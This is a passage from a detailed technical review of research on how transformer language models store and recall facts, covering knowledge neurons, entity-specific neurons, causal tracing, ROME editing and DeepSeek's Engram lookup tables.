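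It is less clear that Balogh's neurons are knowledge neurons in Dai's sense. By Dai's definition, the highest-scoring neurons should support the correct answer, so zeroing them should usually hurt performance. Balogh doesn't state whether the ranking considered the sign of the score. If it used only the size, the lists would include neurons that strongly oppose the answer, which Dai's method discards, and the rise of 8.0 points would be unsurprising. Interactions among the 20 neurons could also have caused the rise.

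Niu's results fit the idea that some of these neurons make factual answers less likely. Niu's group searched GPT-2 for neurons that help it predict "himself" rather than "herself" and found five, three of which are among Balogh's eight. A neuron that favours common grammatical words could well raise the probability of "himself" and lower that of "Paris".

Balogh also took each list of neurons from a single prompt and describes no step for comparing different wordings. Such a step would probably have made little difference here, because neurons that appear for almost every fact would also appear for almost every wording of one fact. Comparing different facts would remove them. Dai's group did this only before editing, when it dropped any neuron shared by 10% or more of a relation's facts.

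The overlap in BERT was much smaller, averaging 0.09 neurons for two facts with different relations. But when Dai's group ranked neurons by activation alone, as a baseline, such pairs shared 1.92 neurons on average, and suppressing the neurons selected this way lowered the probability of the correct answer by just 1.47%. So BERT also has neurons that are active for many unrelated facts, but Dai's attribution score mostly excludes them. Balogh's longer lists also make overlap more likely. Twenty neurons out of 3,072 is nearly 60 times the share that Dai's group selected from BERT.

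The last layer may also be a special case. Balogh found no comparable group of neurons in the other 11 layers. *ACE* (2025) found relatively low activation in the final layers of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and concluded that these layers mainly produce output rather than store knowledge. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) located knowledge neurons mainly in the final layers of a multilingual BERT, but in early, middle and final layers of a multilingual GPT. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts or route them.

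### Neurons for a person or a place

In April 2026, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reported much stronger effects from single neurons in different models. Mor Geva, who led the 2020 work on key-value memories, is one of the four co-authors. Yona's group looked for neurons tied to an entity, such as Barack Obama, rather than to one fact about it. They kept the entity the same and varied the topic, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai's group had varied the wording of one fact.

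The group measured each neuron's activation at the last token of the name. It expressed this as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, and then computed

score = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the entity, and about equally whatever the topic. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six layers for 198 of 200 well-known entities.

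To test whether a neuron controlled recall of facts about an entity, the group multiplied its activation by a negative number, which is a stronger intervention than setting it to zero. With a factor of −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, the intervention substantially reduced recall for that entity without disrupting the model in general.

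The group then tried to get the model to recall facts about an entity without seeing its name. For example, it replaced "Barack Obama" with "X" in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average internal vector for an entity, and activated Obama's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, activating the right neuron put the first token of a correct answer among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time. Using the average vector alone and activating another entity's neuron each did so 1.8% of the time. The 63.3% is probably somewhat high, because the group chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

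Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name shared a top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared one, as did the versions of "Paris" in several scripts. But some different entities shared a neuron too, including Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both pairs of names end in the same word, and the group measured activation at that word, so these neurons may respond partly to the word rather than the entity.

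The results were weaker in most of the other six models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities and 123 that passed the suppression test. Outside the Qwen family, far fewer neurons passed:

| Model | Passed suppression test (of 200) | Of those, passed activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
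| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

For many entities, a single neuron controls what Qwen2.5-7B recalls about the entity. These neurons are often specific to one entity but not to one fact, since the model uses the same neuron to answer questions about Obama's spouse and his birthplace.

The experiments also don't show that the neuron's weights contain those answers. A neuron's value vector is fixed, so Obama's neuron writes in the same direction whatever the question. Other parts of the model must turn that vector into "Michelle" for one question and "Hawaii" for another. The vector might hold both answers in a form that later layers can separate, or it might only identify Obama, leaving later layers to supply the facts from their own weights. Activating the neuron would recover the right answer in either case. Yona's group favours the second explanation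 and describes the neurons as access points to facts spread across other parts of the model.

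## How the view shaped the search for where facts are stored

Researchers moved in steps from the idea that a few neurons store each fact to the idea of access points for facts stored elsewhere, mostly by studying GPT-style models. Many of them started from the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories, which readers had come to treat as a claim about facts.

### From text patterns to facts

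Readers soon conflated the text patterns that Geva's group had found with the facts that Dai's group had looked for. In May 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in an AI Alignment Forum post about Dai and colleagues' work that BERT has neurons that "store relational facts". Hubinger also cited the 2020 study, and suggested that language models might be much less inscrutable than people had thought if their feed-forward layers really do encode simple key-value pairs of knowledge. *Kformer* (2022) cited knowledge neurons as the reason for adding new knowledge to a model through its feed-forward layers.

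In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) used Dai's method to find neurons that help a model recognise social bias, and then amplified them. In reviewing earlier work, they credit Geva's group with noticing neurons that "retrieve factual associations", such as the link from a country to its capital. Geva's study, which came before Dai's, reported no such neuron, and the example about capitals fits Dai's work. This error doesn't affect Pan's experiments, but it makes it look as if two independent studies had found facts in neurons, when only Dai's had looked for them.

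In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues cited the 2020 study for the claim that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, and later work, including Dai's, for the separate claim that these layers store facts.

### Tracing a fact through GPT

Dai's search covered only the blank, where BERT gives its answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every token and layer with a method they called causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

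1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and save all the internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved vector at one token and layer, and measure how much of Seattle's probability returns.

The group did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token ("Needle") in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what feed-forward layers had contributed at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

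In a further test, Meng's group held the feed-forward layers at that token to their noisy outputs. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so those vectors seem to act through the feed-forward layers above them. Holding attention to its noisy outputs did not have this effect. The group also tried integrated gradients, the method on which Dai's score is based, and found causal tracing more informative.

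The position matters because GPT processes text from left to right. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the model processes "Needle" before "located", so it has no information yet about which fact the sentence will need. Meng's group proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve many properties of the subject at this point, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the sentence.

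To test this, the group wrote new facts into one middle layer with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Dai's edit changed the values of a few chosen neurons, whereas ROME treats the layer's whole second matrix as the memory. Meng's group noted that this departs from Geva's neuron-by-neuron view. ROME also defines a "key" differently, as the list of activations of all the layer's neurons at the subject's last token.

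Suppose one wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first averages the layer's activations over 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", which gives a key *k*\*. It then searches for an output vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible. If *W* is the second matrix, written so that it multiplies a column of activations, the new matrix is

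*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*C* records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. For any list of activations *k*, the edit changes the layer's output by *Λ* · (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*. When *k* is *k*\*, this change equals *v*\* − *Wk*\*, so the layer outputs *v*\*. When (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* is zero, the output stays the same. The edit is therefore specific to the extent that other subjects produce different activations. It can alter the value of every neuron in the layer, each in proportion to that neuron's entry in *C*⁻¹*k*\*.

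On 10,000 test edits, ROME raised the share of target answers that GPT-2 XL gave from 22.2% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. Meng's group found that ROME did better than other methods on a harder set of false statements. Its edits carried over to rewordings without affecting other subjects, while the other methods did only one of these well. Niu's group later found that ROME's edits often failed for synonyms and reversed questions.

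### Whether a successful edit locates a fact

Meng's group took ROME's success as support for its account of where facts are stored. But the group also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, successfully writing a new fact into a layer doesn't show that training had stored the old one there.

Many earlier studies, including Dai's, had checked a proposed location for a fact by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, whether one has to edit there, or whether somewhere else would work better. They found that the layers causal tracing picks out are a poor guide to the layers where edits work best.

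This makes sense if recalling a fact involves a route from the subject to the answer. An edit anywhere along the route can push the model towards "Paris" strongly enough to override what it would otherwise have recalled. So the editing results show where one can insert a fact. Causal tracing still gives evidence about where information passes on a normal run, but that is a different question from which weights hold it.

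### From the subject to the answer

In 2023, Geva and colleagues followed that route in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

Preventing the last token from attending to the subject, a few neighbouring layers at a time, cut the probability of the answer by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35–45% at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

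To see what the subject's last token holds by that stage, the group then scored its vector against the vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the subject's starting token vectors gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the models add most of these associations as they run. By cancelling the outputs of different parts in turn, the group found that the associations come mainly from early feed-forward layers.

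This measure captures loose associations as well as facts. GPT-2's top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure therefore provides good evidence that feed-forward layers add related material to the subject's representation, but weaker evidence that they supply the particular fact.

In the last step, attention in the upper layers picks out the answer. The group saw this in about 70% of predictions. The group also found that attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) often encode links between subjects and answers in their weights. Some of the knowledge may therefore be stored outside the feed-forward layers.

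### Why the reported layers differ

The studies seem to disagree about where facts are, but they looked at different moments in this process:

| Study | Model | Token examined | What the group looked for | Where it found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | BERT-base, 12 layers | The blank | Neurons that raise the answer's probability | Mostly the top layers |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | Last token of the subject | Vectors that restore the answer | Middle layers, around layer 15 |
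| Geva and colleagues (2023) | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Last token of the subject | Layers that add related words | Early feed-forward layers |
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | Last token of the name | Neurons that respond to one entity | First six layers, for 198 of 200 entities |

Attention could already have moved information about Ireland to the blank in the many layers before Dai's top-layer neurons. Those neurons may belong to the last stage, where the model turns that information into a word. Dai's method scored activations only at the blank, so it could not have found a neuron that acts at "Ireland". "Middle" and "early" are also closer than they sound, since layer 15 of 48 is less than a third of the way up.

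Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked parts of models from several families. In most GPT models and in LLaMA 3.1 8B, blocking early feed-forward layers damaged recall most. In most Qwen models and in LLaMA 3.2 3B, blocking early attention did more damage. This seems to conflict with Yona's results, which were strongest for early feed-forward neurons in a Qwen model. Both findings could be right if attention has to join "Barack" to "Obama" before a neuron can respond to the full name, since blocking attention would then keep the neuron from responding.

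### Several layers for each fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a subject has to pass through before the model can recall a fact about it. They used 2,000 prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which the vectors for the name need no more processing. They copied the vectors from one layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, this worked from about layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen.

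They then tried to skip layers before that point. They passed one layer's output straight to a later layer and filled the layers in between with vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the starting vectors as a step, so recall usually took several layers. The word "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than LLaMA, since 78.6% of Qwen's routes skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of LLaMA's.

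When the search could end at a later layer, it found a different working route for 80.1% of LLaMA's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. These routes were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use these routes on a normal run or they are leftovers from training.

They conclude that models store each fact across several layers, but the results support only the weaker claim that recall needs several layers. Under the group's definition of a route, some of those layers may only assemble the name or convert the information into a usable form. The method also keeps or skips whole layers, including attention, so it can't show whether a feed-forward layer supplied the fact. The need for several layers could still explain Hase's result, since an edit could succeed at any step that recall depends on, whether or not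 the fact is stored there.

### Adding slots to the layer

One can avoid some of these difficulties by adding a memory to the model, so that at least its location is known. Dai co-wrote two designs of this kind in 2022. *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (2022) adds new keys *K*′ and values *V*′ to an existing feed-forward layer:

FF′(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V* + *f*(*x* · *K*′ᵀ) · *V*′

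The original weights stay fixed while the new ones train on sentences with missing facts, so anything the model learns at that stage must be in the new slots. Because the layer has no softmax, the new slots don't reduce the weight on the old ones.

*Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (2022) corrected facts that the language model T5 had wrong by adding slots to its last decoder layer, 64 for 100 facts and 256 for 1,000. The method grew out of the work on knowledge neurons, but it doesn't rely on one neuron per fact, since there were up to about four times as many facts as slots.

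### Engram's lookup tables

Dai later joined the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and was one of many co-authors on *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026), which introduced a more radical design called Engram. Cheng, Tian and colleagues cite Geva's group for the hypothesis that feed-forward layers are key-value memories, and describe Dai's knowledge neurons as "responsible for storing distinct facts", which is bolder than Dai's own wording in 2022. They object that ordinary transformers have no direct way to look anything up. A model may need several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person, which a table could supply in a single step.

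At each token, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as capitalised and uncapitalised forms. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence into a row number, picks a row of trained numbers from a table. Different sequences sometimes share a row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, and joins the rows into one vector *e*.

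The row depends only on those few tokens, so it may not suit the context. A gate therefore decides how much of it to use. With *h* for the current vector in the residual stream and *d* for its length, Engram computes

*k* = *W*ₖ*e*, *v* = *W*ᵥ*e*

*α* = *σ*(norm(*h*) · norm(*k*) / √*d*)

and adds roughly *αv* to the residual stream. The function *σ* keeps *α* between 0 and 1, and norm rescales a vector to a standard size. If what the table returns doesn't match the context, *α* is close to 0 and the model mostly ignores it.

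A feed-forward layer compares its input with every key and can learn to respond to different wordings of the same thing. Engram reads only a few rows, but the tokens must match exactly each time. "The capital of Ireland" and "the capital city of Ireland" end in different three-word sequences, so they lead to different rows. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens at the ends of names and stock phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". These are closer to the text patterns of the 2020 study than to Dai's relational facts.

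Engram also works best early in the network. When the group tried a single table at each layer of a 12-layer model in turn, layer 2 was best. Dai's 2022 work on T5 put its slots in the last layer, near the output, whereas Engram helps while the model is still resolving what a phrase refers to.

### Whether the facts moved

Cheng and colleagues compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and trained on the same data. Both use a mixture of experts, in which many small feed-forward networks replace one large one and each token passes through only a few of them. For the Engram model, they cut the number of selectable experts from 72 to 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for the tables.

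The group then switched the tables off in the trained model. Scores on factual questions fell to 29–44% of their previous level, while scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided, fell only to 81–93%. The group concluded that the model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the tables.

But it also warned that switching off a part the model trained with makes the rest of the model run under conditions it wasn't trained for, which could add noise to the results. General damage can't be the whole explanation, or reading comprehension would have collapsed too. Still, the tables might mainly help the model recognise names, while many of the facts are stored in the experts. Removing the tables would then block access to facts the model still stores, which is the same ambiguity as with Yona's entity neurons.

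The comparison with the table-free model helps to put the drop in perspective:

| Test | No tables | 5.7 billion table parameters | 18.5 billion table parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Without the tables, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, which would take it from 50.7 to about 15. Yet a model trained without tables scores 48.8, only 1.9 points below the full model. The gap should be much larger if the tables held facts that an ordinary model lacks. It seems more likely that most of the facts, or the means of reaching them, moved from the experts to the tables during training. The larger gain in reasoning fits the group's view that the tables reduce the work of the early layers, which leaves more of the network for other things.

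A computer can also keep the tables in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows in advance. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed the group's test models by at most 2.8%.

DeepSeek put Engram into a full-scale model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in September 2026. According to DeepSeek (2026), this version looks up the last two, three and four tokens at two points in the network, with eight tables for each length at each point. Each of the 48 tables has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. Together they hold 196 billion parameters, and the rest of the model has 552 billion.
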